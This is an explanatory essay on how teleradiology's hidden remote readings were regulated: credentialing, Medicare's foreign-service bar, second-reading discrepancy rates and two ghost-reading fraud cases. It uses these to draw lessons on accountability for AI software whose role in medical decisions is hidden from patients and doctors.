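# Accountability for AI judgments that end users never see: lessons from the regulation of teleradiology

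## How a scan is read at a distance, and what makes a judgment hidden

Teleradiology is the reading of medical scans by a radiologist at another site, sometimes in another country. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, and they can do much of this work from the images and the patient's history, without seeing the patient. Hospitals can therefore send scans to radiologists whom the patient never meets and the treating doctor often does not know. Since the 1990s, regulators, insurers, courts and the profession have developed rules for holding these radiologists to account, with mixed success.

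Software now plays a similar role in many professional decisions. A program may rank a hospital's scans, draft a radiologist's report or prepare an insurer's refusal, and the person affected may never learn that it was used. Such a program is a hidden AI component, meaning software whose output shapes a professional decision without being visible to at least one person who relies on that decision or is subject to it. Teleradiology has a long record of the same problem, with people rather than software making the hidden judgments. How much of that record applies to software depends on why each rule worked, which in turn depends on how a scan travels.

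### Why hospitals began sending scans away

The military was an early user of teleradiology, sending images of deployed personnel to specialists at base hospitals. *Emergency Teleradiology* lists a link between Massachusetts General Hospital and an X-ray machine at Boston's Logan Airport among the first civilian examples. In 1994 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body of US radiologists, issued its first technical standard for the practice. *Quality care and safety know no borders* (Borgstede and Wilcox, 2007) describes the standard as covering staff qualifications, equipment, licensing, liability and quality control.

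Teleradiology became an industry because hospitals needed scans read at night. By the early 2000s emergency departments were ordering far more CT and ultrasound scans, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, required round-the-clock cover. Brice (2003) reported in *Globalization comes to radiology* that there was enough imaging in 2001 to occupy 7,000 more radiologists, while about 900 newly certified ones entered the field each year. A radiologist who worked a night shift typically needed half or all of the next day to recover. Nighthawk Radiology Services avoided this by having 16 US-trained radiologists in Sydney read the scans during their own daytime. They were on course to read more than 300,000 studies in 2003, up from 100,000 the year before. They gave only provisional opinions, partly because federal law bars Medicare from paying for readings done abroad.

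Few small hospitals could keep a specialist for every kind of scan, even by day. *ACR White Paper on Teleradiology Practice* (Silva, Breslau and colleagues, 2013) lists cover for these hospitals among the important benefits of teleradiology. It reports that the outsourcing of night work peaked in 2010, at half of US radiology practices. Many practices then took the work back, and the teleradiology companies sought growth in official reports and whole hospital contracts.

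Reading at a distance nevertheless kept spreading. In *The Current State of Teleradiology Across the United States* (2019), a survey of ACR members, 85.6% of the 731 respondents whose main job was not teleradiology had done some within the past ten years. This includes radiologists who read for another site of their own organisation, who are much less hidden than overseas contractors: 84.4% reported such internal work and 45.7% reported work for outside institutions. During the pandemic, many radiologists began working from home. *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* reports that about 65% of institutions set up home workstations. The contractors have grown too. In August 2026 the US company Radiology Partners agreed to buy Everlight Radiology, which serves hospitals in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa,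 according to Imaging Technology News' *Radiology Partners Acquires Everlight Radiology* (2026).

The shortage of radiologists persists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study in which the number of US radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. The share leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology's research institute. The shortage affects outpatients, who waited 27% longer between scan and interpretation in 2024 than in 2023, according to the Medicare data reported in Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). Practices once used night readers because radiologists' time was scarce, and they now adopt AI for much the same reason.

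### One scan, from order to decision

Suppose a woman arrives at a small rural hospital at two in the morning, confused after a fall. The emergency doctor examines her, suspects bleeding in the skull and orders a head CT. The hospital has no radiologist on site overnight, so it contracts with a teleradiology company.

Some safeguards apply well before that night. Before a remote radiologist reads for the hospital, the hospital checks the radiologist's licence, training and record, which is called credentialing. In the next step, privileging, it decides to let the radiologist perform specified services for its patients. A company's radiologists may need both at every hospital they serve, and Brice met one in Bangalore who was reading for as many as 35. Since 2011, a federal rule has let US hospitals rely on the supplying institution's decisions instead, an arrangement called credentialing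 by proxy.

The technologist who runs the scanner is the last person in the imaging chain to see the patient. The images then go to the hospital's digital archive and out over an encrypted connection. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* describes a German network that works this way, in which eight smaller hospitals send their CT scans to on-call radiologists between ten at night and seven in the morning. The remote radiologist sees the images, the doctor's request and sometimes the patient's earlier scans, which matter because an old abnormality can look like a new one. In the *ESR teleradiology survey* (2016), which the European Society of Radiology (ESR) ran among its members, 48.9% of respondents said that the off-site reader could open earlier studies and results in the hospital's systems, and 15.7% said that the reader could not. Silva and colleagues point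 out that the outside radiologist will not have met the technologist, which makes it harder for them to ask each other about a doubtful image.

The radiologist writes a preliminary read, a provisional interpretation that lets urgent treatment start. If the scan shows a bleed, the radiologist should also telephone. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, which is guidance and expressly not a legal standard of care, warns that a preliminary report will very likely be incomplete. It asks the hospital to label and archive the report because clinical decisions may have been based on it. The emergency doctor reads a few lines from someone who may be a stranger and decides whether to send the woman to a neurosurgeon or keep her under observation. In principle, the doctor can call back with a question. In the *ESR teleradiology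 survey*, 53.8% of respondents said the off-site radiologist could be reached by telephone at all hours, and 16.3% said there was no way to discuss the results with that radiologist.

In the morning a radiologist at the hospital interprets the same images and signs the final read, the official interpretation for which the signer is responsible. This second reading is called an over-read. If the two readings differ significantly, the ACR's guidance requires the correction to reach the treating doctor as soon as possible and the final report to document that communication. Under many newer contracts, however, the remote radiologist issues the final report, and no one else reads the scan unless a doctor asks.

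The patient may well see that report before her doctor does. Nearly half of radiology reports now reach the patient first, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). She can learn little from it about the overnight reading. The ACR's suggested format has a place for the referring doctor's name but none for a preliminary reader's. The *ESR white paper on teleradiology* (2014) goes further in principle, calling for the report to name the person who interpreted the examination and for the imaging site to tell the patient beforehand that a remote service may read it.

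### Hidden from whom

The woman in the example and her emergency doctor are both end users of the reading, meaning people who rely on the finished decision or are subject to it. The radiologist who signs in the morning is the signing professional. A judgment can be hidden from any one of these people without being hidden from the others, and the consequences depend on who can't see it.

In teleradiology, the remote reader is usually hidden from the patient. In the *ESR teleradiology survey*, 52.2% of respondents said that patients did not know at all about the outsourcing of readings, and only 8% said that patients had to give informed consent. These are radiologists' impressions of what patients know, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but radiologists probably don't underestimate their patients' knowledge by much. A patient who doesn't know about the remote reader cannot object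 beforehand or name that reader in a complaint afterwards, though she can still be well protected if someone else in the process monitors the reader's work.

The treating doctor usually provides this protection, and it is lost when a judgment is hidden from the doctor who relies on it. A doctor who knows the local radiologist has a sense of when to trust a confident statement in a report and when to call. Brice found that referring doctors were uneasy about strangers diagnosing their patients. The head of an Atlanta practice said the complaints stopped once the doctors learned the credentials of the reader in Bangalore and saw the quality of the reports. A name and a track record can therefore partly replace acquaintance, but they cannot replace conversation. *Radiology Access in Rural Germany*, a recent survey, found that referring doctors still worried about teleradiologists who do not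 communicate with them.

In teleradiology, a judgment is less often hidden from the professional who signs the report, because that person has normally read the scan. A service that the Indian company Wipro began in 2002 came close to being an exception. A junior radiologist in Bangalore dictated a draft report, and a subspecialist there reviewed it. An American radiologist then used the reviewed draft as a guide while viewing the images, and edited and signed the report. "It is like manual computer-aided diagnosis," a Wipro manager told Brice. The American radiologist knew about the draft and could telephone the subspecialist, but might see only the corrected version if the subspecialist had changed the junior's text. A treating doctor who saw only the signature could not tell that anyone in Bangalore had been involved.

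The American College of Radiology counts a person's draft opinion on a scan as an interpretation even if only the radiologist who signs the report sees it, because its guidance defines an interpretation by its content and the intellectual activity behind it. The purpose is to stop staff who are not physicians from interpreting scans and calling it "drafting". The guidance does not extend this test to software. If it did, a program that writes findings from images would be interpreting them, however thoroughly a radiologist edited the text afterwards.

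### The same scan with software in the chain

In another version of the woman's case, a program checks incoming CT scans for signs of bleeding and moves the suspicious ones to the top of the remote radiologist's list. RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology* describes ranking urgent cases as one of the existing uses of AI in remote reading. The radiologist sees the list, perhaps with some entries flagged, and may treat the order as given. The emergency doctor sees only how long the report takes, and the patient sees nothing. If the program missed her bleed and her scan waited behind forty others, the radiologist could eventually read it correctly, and all the harm would come from the delay. That delay would look the same as one caused by a busy night. Only an audit log, the computer record of who opened, changed or signed what and when, could help a later investigator tell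 which had caused it, and only if the log also recorded the ranking.

Radiologists who use a detection tool get plenty of evidence of its false alarms, because they have to deal with them, but very little of the findings it misses. "Detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down," Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), because someone must work out which detections are real.

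A drafting program's contribution becomes hidden at a different point, when the radiologist signs the report. The program produces the text from the images, and the radiologist reads and edits it. Before signing, the radiologist can see the program's words, though not necessarily what in the images prompted them, and has no one to telephone about them, as there would be if a subspecialist in Bangalore had written the draft. After signing, the words are the radiologist's, and the emergency doctor and the patient receive ordinary medical prose with a doctor's name under it. No one can later separate the two contributions unless the system keeps the original draft. The ACR's reason for archiving preliminary reports is that someone may have acted on them, which does not obviously cover a draft that only the radiologist saw. That draft may still have influenced the report through automation bias,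 the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking.

With a risk score, the hidden judgment comes after the radiologist's report. The hospital's record system might combine the CT findings with the woman's age, blood pressure and test results to estimate her chance of deteriorating in the next day. The score goes to the emergency doctor, who is now the signing professional because they sign the discharge or admission. The radiologist may not know that the system used the report in a calculation. The doctor sees a percentage but not how much weight the program gave each input. If the system only raises an alert above some threshold, a low score appears as an empty space on the screen, which a tired doctor can easily take as reassurance. The patient learns only that she is going home, not that the system calculated a score.

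### Four questions for every case

Four questions show how far anyone is accountable for a hidden judgment: who vetted the person or program that made it, who can sanction that person or program, who checks the work, and who is liable for errors.

A human night reader is vetted through a state licence and the hospital's own credentialing and privileging. As a sanction, a state board can suspend the licence, and a hospital can withdraw the privileges. In *Report of the ACR Task Force on International Teleradiology*, Moore, Allen and colleagues considered licensure the strongest means of control over a reader outside the country. Both mechanisms depend on an identifiable person with a career to protect. An AI program may have a performance record to examine, but it has no career, so any sanction has to fall on the company that sells it or the institution that runs it.

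Where there is a morning radiologist, they check the remote readings; otherwise, a sample is checked. In RADPEER, the ACR's peer-review scheme, a radiologist who reads a patient's new scan also scores their agreement with the previous reading on a scale from 1 to 4. But in the *ESR teleradiology survey*, 32.6% of respondents said their organisation had no quality assurance system for teleradiology. When a program drafts the report, the person who signs it is supposed to check it, but they have usually read the program's answer before reaching their own.

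Harmed patients are usually compensated through the radiologist's liability insurance, which is less reliable when the radiologist is far away. Moore and colleagues warned that an American court might find an overseas radiologist liable and still have no practical way to enforce the judgment, and that suspending a licence does not compensate the patient. If a hidden program harms a patient, an American court may be able to enforce a judgment against the vendor, the hospital and the signing doctor, but the patient first has to find out that a program was used.

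## Overnight readings from abroad and the second reading at home

In the early 2000s American radiologists called remote overnight reading "nighthawk" work, which was also the name of the largest company in the business. That company's radiologists in Sydney could work by day, and so could radiologists in Jerusalem and Bangalore, because two in the morning in New York is about nine in the morning in Jerusalem and around noon in Bangalore.

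In 2003 the head of one such company estimated that there were about 20 competitors, according to Brice. Three University of Minnesota radiologists had founded Virtual Radiologic Consultants less than two years earlier. It had 18 radiologists in places as far apart as Bangalore, Paris, Maui and Minneapolis, and expected to read about 180,000 studies that year for some 200 hospitals in 30 states.

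The usual customer was the local radiology practice, which paid the nighthawk company $50 to $80 for each preliminary read and could not bill Medicare for it. The next day, one of the practice's own radiologists read the same scan, signed the final read and billed Medicare for that. The practice therefore checked the preliminary reads it bought and could soon tell if they were poor.

### Why the foreign reading stayed preliminary

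Practices that had already paid a qualified specialist abroad to read a scan repeated the work at home mainly because of a payment rule much older than teleradiology. Medicare has excluded most foreign care since Congress created the programme in 1965. Section 1862(a)(4) of the Social Security Act, in the Social Security Administration's *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*, forbids payment for services "which are not provided within the United States". The exceptions cover some stays in foreign hospitals and the doctors' and ambulance services that go with them. The regulation that applies the statute, 42 CFR 411.9, repeats the bar and defines the United States as the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

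Neither text deals with a radiologist in Sydney who reads the scan of a patient in Ohio. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, ruled out the argument that such a service takes place where the patient is when it revised its benefit manual in February 2007. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007) bars Medicare from paying for a medical service, "or a portion of it", that a provider has subcontracted to someone outside the country. In CMS's example, a radiologist in India analyses imaging tests performed on a Medicare patient in the United States, and Medicare pays neither the radiologist nor the American facility for the work done in India. If the rule had not covered the facility, a hospital could have bought a cheap reading abroad and billed it as its own.

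CMS called this a clarification, and the overseas companies had long done only preliminary reads because they already understood the rule this way. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific* described the new wording as a response to American radiologists' fear of Indian competition, which it called "more mythical than real" so far.

The companies' behaviour inside the United States is good evidence that payment, more than clinical caution, kept the second reading in place. In September 2003 Virtual Radiologic hired a separate group of radiologists, all in the country, to do final reads by day. Other companies were considering final reads too, and could send Medicare cases to American radiologists and the remaining 80% or so of the work to their foreign offices. In 2007 Nighthawk paid $53 million for Radlinx, a competitor whose doctors all worked in the United States, and one of its executives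 said the purchase should ease concerns about Medicare readings done abroad. Few customers would have bought final reads from a distance if they had thought a second reading medically necessary.

There were also reasons besides payment for the second reading. Nighthawk at first declined to do final reads because it did not want the practices that hired it to see it as a competitor. Hospitals in other countries have no rule like Medicare's, but a radiologist still checks the night's reports in the morning because trainees do much of the night work.

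Medicare still does not pay for services furnished outside the United States, apart from the hospital exceptions. As of September 2026, the basic rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusions from Medicare and Limitations on Medicare Payment* had the same wording as in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). CMS kept the example of the Indian radiologist when it reissued the relevant part of its manual in 2009, and the example was still there in November 2024.

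The rule's most persistent critic is Arjun Kalyanpur, the nighthawk radiologist whom Brice met in Bangalore. Kalyanpur and Mathur (2023), in *Offshore reporting of radiologic examinations supplementing healthcare delivery worthy of Medicare reimbursement*, argued that the rule was meant to stop patients from travelling abroad for procedures and then claiming the cost. In their view, it makes no sense to apply it to a radiologist with full American certification who works in India, and the compulsory second reading wastes the time of a profession already short of people. Kalyanpur runs a company that would gain from a change, but he and Mathur are probably right that no one designed the rule to check radiologists' work. How much would be lost without the second reading depends on how often it finds something.

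### How often the second reader disagreed

The study of the German overnight network, *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, comes close to isolating the effect of distance. The same 20 radiologists at a university hospital read both the hospital's own after-hours CT scans and those from the smaller hospitals in the network. For the outside scans, they had no access to earlier images and could not speak to the patient. An attending radiologist reviewed all the reports on the next working day. Two senior radiologists then compared the original and revised reports, without knowing who had written them, and judged how much each change mattered.

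The reviewers had changed 1,215 of 7,209 reports (17%), and the changes were clinically important in 433 (6% of the total). These important changes corrected errors such as missed fractures and wrong estimates of the age of a stroke. Distance seemed to make no difference, since 5.8% of the 1,700 teleradiology reports and 6.1% of the 5,509 in-house reports had important changes. The researchers had expected the remote readings to be worse.

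Rates at other hospitals are similar. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 CT and MRI scans that trainees in Nottingham had read over 21 nights in 2022. Consultants disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%), and 56 of the disagreements (5.6% of all scans) could have altered the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found differences between trainees' and consultants' reports in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, and major differences in 6%.

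None of these studies is about nighthawks. Trainees wrote all the first reports in Nottingham and 69% of those in Germany, whereas the leading overseas companies employed fully qualified, American-trained radiologists. A 2003 study by Erly and colleagues, which the German researchers cite, may be a closer comparison. Qualified general radiologists read emergency head CTs remotely, and the second reader significantly disagreed with 2% of their reports. That figure covers only head scans, and the rate may be higher for other types. In Nottingham, consultants disagreed with 11.7% of reports on the head and nervous system but 21.6% of those on the chest, abdomen and pelvis.

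It is much harder to find out how many of the disagreements changed a patient's outcome. The German researchers had to delete all identifying data, so they could not follow patients up. They cite earlier work in which a discrepancy changed the outcome in fewer than 1% of cases. The Nottingham researchers checked the records of the discrepant cases after two years and found no documented harm, even among the 18 patients whose overnight report had missed or misjudged something critical. They think prompt correction in the morning may explain this but acknowledge that their study cannot show it. So about one overnight report in 17 needed a correction that might have mattered, and the share of those corrections that did matter is unknown but probably small.

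All these rates are calculated as if the second reader were right. Sometimes the second reader will have been wrong, which makes the first reader's error rate look higher than it was. Another bias lowers the rate. In both the German and the Nottingham hospitals, the senior radiologist was reviewing a colleague's report, and someone who has just read "no fracture" may look less hard for one. If both readers missed a fracture, the study recorded agreement.

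### When the correction reaches nobody

A second reading helps the patient only if someone acts on it, and by then the patient has often gone home. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, from an urban teaching hospital, gives the example of a patient with a headache whose head CT looks normal to the trainee on duty. The emergency doctor diagnoses a harmless headache and sends the patient home. Up to 36 hours later, a staff radiologist reads the scan and finds bleeding inside the skull, and the hospital has to call the patient back urgently.

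Some of this delay is avoidable. Aaron Sodickson, a Harvard radiologist, said in an interview with CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, that some hospitals give the second reading low priority because someone has already read the scan. If the first reader missed something urgent, the patient waits longer for treatment.

Other corrections arrive on time, but no one acts on them. Adam Schaffer, a hospital doctor who analyses claims for CRICO, described a patient who comes to an emergency department on a Saturday night, short of breath. The doctor orders a chest CT to check for a blood clot in the lungs. A teleradiologist finds no clot and nothing else urgent, and the patient feels better and goes home. On Monday morning the hospital's radiologist rereads the scan and agrees there is no clot, but notices a small lung nodule. It might be an early cancer, so she recommends another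 scan in six months and files her report in the electronic record.

The emergency doctor has probably finished their shift. They may not know that a second reading was due, because the teleradiologist's report looked complete. The patient is at home and believes the scan was clear. Although everyone has done their job, no one will arrange the follow-up scan. Schaffer said that variations of this story appeared in closed malpractice claims.

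Medicare's auditors once argued that readings like the one on Monday were not patient care. *Medicare ER payment policies remain murky* (2004), an article in Diagnostic Imaging by Thomas Greeson, a lawyer whose clients included Nighthawk, describes a 1993 review by the inspector general of the US health department. The review covered emergency X-rays that a radiologist had interpreted after another doctor had already done so. Where the patient had left before the radiologist's reading or on the same day, the inspector general concluded that the reading had not affected treatment and that Medicare should treat it as the hospital's quality control. From 1996 Medicare paid for only one interpretation of each emergency X-ray. If two doctors claimed, it was supposed to pay the one whose reading had contributed directly to the diagnosis and treatment.

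In 2004 the inspector general announced another review, this time including CT and MRI, and asked whether readings done the next day deserved payment. Because of the bar on foreign services, those were usually the readings that local practices could bill for. Greeson proposed that Medicare pay the local radiologist as long as a qualified radiologist's preliminary report had reached the treating doctor in time.

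The lung nodule shows what is wrong with the inspector general's test. The Monday reading came too late to affect Saturday's treatment, but it contained the only finding that called for further care. If the hospital can't get that finding to someone who will act on it, though, the reading has as little effect on the patient as the inspector general supposed.

Schaffer suggested handling over-reads the way some hospitals handle tests pending at discharge, whose results arrive after the patient has left. Blood cultures that take days to grow are one example. These hospitals assign named clinicians to follow up the tests and use notification systems that track whether someone has received and dealt with each result. Schaffer also wanted the doctor who orders an overnight scan to know that a second reading will follow, and the second radiologist to contact that doctor directly about any new finding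 that needs action.

He offered this as an idea and gave no results from a hospital that had tried it. It seems sound, but adding over-reads to an existing list would not be enough. An overnight report can look finished, unlike a blood culture still awaiting its laboratory result, so the hospital would first have to mark the report as provisional and record that a second reading is outstanding.

The hospital would also have to decide which corrections to pass on. In Nottingham, consultants' corrections went through an alert system if they changed the patient's treatment, which happened fewer than three times a night. But Dean and colleagues classed a discrepancy as minor if it would not change acute management, and that would probably include a small nodule that needs another scan in six months. To catch such nodules, the hospital would have to follow up nearly seven discrepancies a night.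 One clinician could manage that if it were clearly their job.

### What the second reading was worth

The second reading caught important errors but took a lot of work. In both the Nottingham and the German studies, senior radiologists reviewed about 17 reports for every clinically important correction. Kalyanpur and Mathur call this duplication, which is a fair criticism, especially where the first reader is as well qualified as the second. A practice could review only a sample and still learn how reliable its night readers were, but it would lose the corrections for every patient outside the sample. Most of those corrections involve omissions, which a fresh look is good at finding. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 important discrepancies were findings that the trainee had not mentioned.

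The second reading also gave the patient an American radiologist who had signed the report and was answerable for it, which was valuable because a foreign reader could be hard to sue. But Medicare's rule did little to make the signature meaningful, because it specifies where the work must take place and includes no test of how carefully the American radiologist looked at the images. Writing in *Teleradiology*, the same Bangalore radiologist (Kalyanpur 2009) distinguished a "preread", where a local radiologist goes through the whole study again, from a "ghost" read, where the local radiologist merely signs. Radiologists at a conference in Chicago had told him of mass emails from Indian providers offering cheap prereads. One provider hinted in its email that its reports would be so good that no American or European radiologist need review them. The Reddy and Radiology Group cases both concerned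 reports that radiologists had signed without reviewing the images.

A preread and a ghost read look the same from the outside, because both produce a report with an American signature and the same Medicare claim. The difference would show in how often the American radiologist disagrees with the overnight reading. A radiologist who signs thousands of overnight reports without changing any either has an exceptional night reader or habitually signs without looking at the images.

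That rate was perhaps the most useful product of the arrangement, because practices could use it to judge individual night readers. The president of an Atlanta practice told Brice that Kalyanpur had read for it for nine months without a notable discrepancy. He had an interest in praising a reader he had hired, but he could make the claim only because his own colleagues had read the same scans. Few practices could have made the same claim about their daytime radiologists, whose reports no one routinely checked.

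To produce such a record, a hospital has to keep the first report and know who wrote it. The German researchers had to leave out 255 reports because someone had edited them before the morning review and the system had overwritten the original text. They also could not calculate rates for individual radiologists because they had deleted the names for data protection. If a program drafts the reports, the hospital can easily record its name, though it also needs to note the version, and the original draft can still be overwritten in the same way.

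The prospect of a second reading could also weaken the vetting of the first reader. Eric Trefelner, who ran a nighthawk company in California, told Brice that a radiologist with no American certification had called him asking for work. The man said he didn't need certification because nighthawks gave only preliminary reports. Trefelner had heard the same argument three or four times from people abroad. But in the hours before the second reading, the emergency doctor has only the first report to go on.

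As the companies moved into final reads, practices lost the correction that a second reading provided and the running record of errors. Brice reported this concern in 2003, when the change was only beginning. The companies liked final reads because they paid better, and the local radiologists liked them because they no longer had to spend the morning reading the previous night's scans.

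## Two cases of doctors who signed reports without looking at the scans

When a remote radiologist issues the final read, the signature on it is often the hospital's only assurance that a qualified doctor looked at the images. In two American cases, the government argued that this assurance was false for thousands of reports. Both cases involved teleradiology companies in Atlanta where the first person to look at the scans cost less than an American radiologist. When The Radiology Group settled in 2024, it admitted much of what the government alleged. Rajashakher Reddy contested the charges. A jury convicted him in 2011, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later.

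### The case against Rajashakher Reddy

Reddy, a licensed and board-certified radiologist, owned Reddy Solutions, which read scans for hospitals in the Southeast, most of which had no full-time radiologist. The company issued up to 2,000 reports a day. It lawfully employed technicians called radiology practice assistants to look at the images and draft reports. According to Ridley's *Teleradiology firm RSI hit with ghosting-related charges*, a radiologist then had to review the images independently, correct the draft and sign it.

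The November 2009 indictment alleged that Reddy had skipped the review. Prosecutors said that between May 2007 and January 2008 he signed more than 40,000 reports on scans that no doctor had looked at, and that clients paid over $1.5 million for them. According to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011), he sometimes logged in only to sign, and sometimes had his staff sign with his password.

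Much of the evidence came from the company's computers. The access logs of its image archive showed that Reddy had viewed images 5,840 times, while 71,512 reports were issued under his name in about eight months. Dozens of those reports were signed while he was on a plane without internet access. Employees testified that he signed so quickly that he did not seem to be opening the images, and the government's expert radiologist said no one could physically have done that much work.

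Investigators subpoenaed the access logs in late January 2008. Witnesses said Reddy told employees to destroy the originals and fabricate new ones that showed him viewing images the assistants had in fact viewed.

The jury convicted the radiologist on 32 of 37 counts, including obstructing the investigation. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

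In August 2013 a federal appeals court vacated all of Reddy's convictions and sent the case back for retrial. Judge Voorhees's opinion in *United States of America versus Rajashakher P. Reddy* (2013) held that the trial court should have let the jury hear about another radiologist's review of Reddy's reports. The appeals court did not find that Reddy had read the scans, and it called the circumstantial evidence against him strong. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *November 2014 Public Board Actions List* (2014) includes an order reinstating his licence.

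### What the access logs could prove

If the logs were complete, Reddy could have looked at the images for at most 8.2% of the reports he signed, even if each of the 5,840 views was of a different patient's scan. He would have signed more than 65,000 reports without seeing the images.

But the logs were incomplete. They recorded images viewed through the company's main server in Atlanta, including by radiologists working from home, but not images viewed through servers at client hospitals. Reddy said he had spent much of his time at one of these hospitals, Upson Regional Medical Center. Another of the company's doctors had also worked there, and the logs showed that doctor viewing only 64 images for about 7,077 reports. The 2009 indictment alleged no fraud in any other doctor's reports, so unless prosecutors overlooked fraud by this doctor, the logs left out almost all of the images that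 doctor viewed.

The company's IT director, who testified for the prosecution, called the logs "junk". One of the assistants, Mike Lowery, remembered 4 July 2007 because he and Reddy had set a company record that day. The logs showed 26 views by Reddy and 253 reports. Lowery called the figure of 26 "ridiculous" because Reddy had been "in his ear" all day about mistakes in the drafts.

The flight evidence was better because it did not depend on the record of views. It strongly suggests that someone else was using Reddy's password, but it is weaker evidence that no doctor had read the scans, since Reddy could have read some before boarding and left the staff to send the reports.

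Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist whom the defence wanted to call as an expert, did the review that the jury never heard about. He compared 1,060 of Reddy's reports with the images, using the RADPEER scale, and agreed with 1,053. The defence argued that assistants without a radiologist's training could not have been right so often, so Reddy must have read the images. Only 336 of the reports came from the period in the indictment, but Voorhees thought that was enough for a jury to consider.

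The review had weaknesses. Sacks chose which reports to check from random batches of 50, partly by "gut feeling", and could see Reddy's conclusions as he looked at the images. He disagreed with fewer than 1% of the reports, far below the rate in Nottingham. A lower rate was to be expected, because Reddy was not a trainee and most of his reports were on plain X-rays, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Sacks was lenient.

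A stricter review would still have been only indirect evidence of whether the radiologist had read the scan, because a capable assistant can draft a correct report that the radiologist never checks. The same problem arises when software writes the draft. As the program becomes more accurate, an accuracy check becomes a weaker test of whether the radiologist looked at the images.

### What the Radiology Group admitted

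The Radiology Group read scans for hospitals, urgent care centres and family doctors across the United States. In March 2024 the company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, agreed to pay $3.1 million, about $2.7 million of it to the federal government and the rest to the states. The *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, contains the facts they admitted.

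Contractors in India looked at the images and wrote draft reports. They could not practise medicine in the United States, and the company knew it could bill federal programmes only if a licensed radiologist in the country reviewed all the images and corrected the draft. The company admitted that in "some instances" this did not happen. The main example was a man called Radiologist A in the settlement, who signed over 100,000 reports between April 2013 and July 2019. He repeatedly approved drafts without reviewing the relevant images, and often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds.

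In December 2017 he approved a report on a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds. A CT scan contains from 50 to more than 1,000 images. Even if this one had only 50, he would have had to look at more than three a second, with no time left to read the draft.

The company could have foreseen this, because it had begun timing its radiologists earlier that year. Its review described Radiologist A's times as "notably short", and in October it told him to achieve "more realistic" ones. The 16-second approval came two months later. The instruction was also poor, because a radiologist can meet it by leaving each report open for longer.

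The company also admitted that it had often billed for other radiologists' work under Lalaji's name. An employee who lived in the United Kingdom did some of that work, although the company knew that Medicare did not pay for services performed abroad.

The Justice Department's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* alleged that the company's internal reports showed certain radiologists had signed more than 10,000 reports in a month. It also alleged that the two owners did less than 10% of the readings but were listed as the responsible radiologist on over 80% of claims to the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care. The complaint said that the billing company emailed Lalaji a chart in January 2016 listing the 12 radiologists who had done the work and showing that the bills would go out under the two owners' names.

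The government called the resulting claims knowingly false. The company admitted only that it had received money for claims that broke the programmes' billing rules and that it knew what several of those rules were. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the remaining allegations were true.

### How many seconds a report gets

Radiologist A's total of 100,000 reports is less damning than it sounds. If he worked for the company throughout those 76 months, he signed about 1,300 reports a month, or one every ten minutes if he worked 22 ten-hour days a month. He may have worked there for a shorter time, and therefore faster, but the times for individual scans are much stronger evidence against him than the total.

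A radiologist who signs 10,000 reports a month, working the same hours without breaks, has only 79 seconds per report to open the images, look through them, read the draft and correct it. Even working 12 hours a day for 30 days straight would allow only 130 seconds. Reddy's reports came to almost 9,000 a month, or about 89 seconds each at the original working hours.

An average like this can't prove that a radiologist skipped the images, because a plain X-ray takes much less time to read than a CT scan. Reddy's lawyers argued that the government should have used relative value units, which weight each scan by its complexity. By that measure, they said, he had done only slightly more work than the company's next most productive radiologist. A high monthly total is therefore best used as a reason to examine the times for individual scans. The same caution applies to the figures on how fast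 doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials.

Courts do take such times seriously. In November 2025 the appeals court that had reversed Reddy's convictions upheld the convictions of a Georgia nurse practitioner who had signed bogus orders for medical equipment and falsely attested that she had assessed the patients herself. Bloomberg Law's *Nurse Practitioner's Fraud, Kickback Convictions Hold on Appeal* (2025) reports that she routinely signed several orders in "impossibly short time clusters". The orders also contained inconsistent information, so prosecutors did not have to rely on timing alone.

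### Why the government treated it as fraud

A patient who sues for malpractice normally has to show that a careless reading caused harm. The government did not have to show this in either case, because its complaint was about who had done the work. Voorhees noted that there was no evidence of harm to any of Reddy's patients. Reddy's company had called the matter an administrative issue that did not affect patient care, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges*. The lack of such evidence might have defeated a malpractice suit, but it did not answer the charge that hospitals had paid for a radiologist's opinion and received an assistant's. The federal health care fraud statute, quoted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), does not require injury to a patient, though serious injury raises the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20.

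Reddy's company usually billed the hospitals, which then billed Medicare or the patient's insurer. The prosecutors therefore charged Reddy with causing a hospital to claim for services that no one had provided. If they were right, the hospital was a victim of the fraud and had also unknowingly submitted a false claim.

The Radiology Group submitted claims itself, and the government sued it under the False Claims Act. Under this civil law, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a federal programme is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The claims were false because the standard Medicare form certifies that the services were "personally furnished by me".

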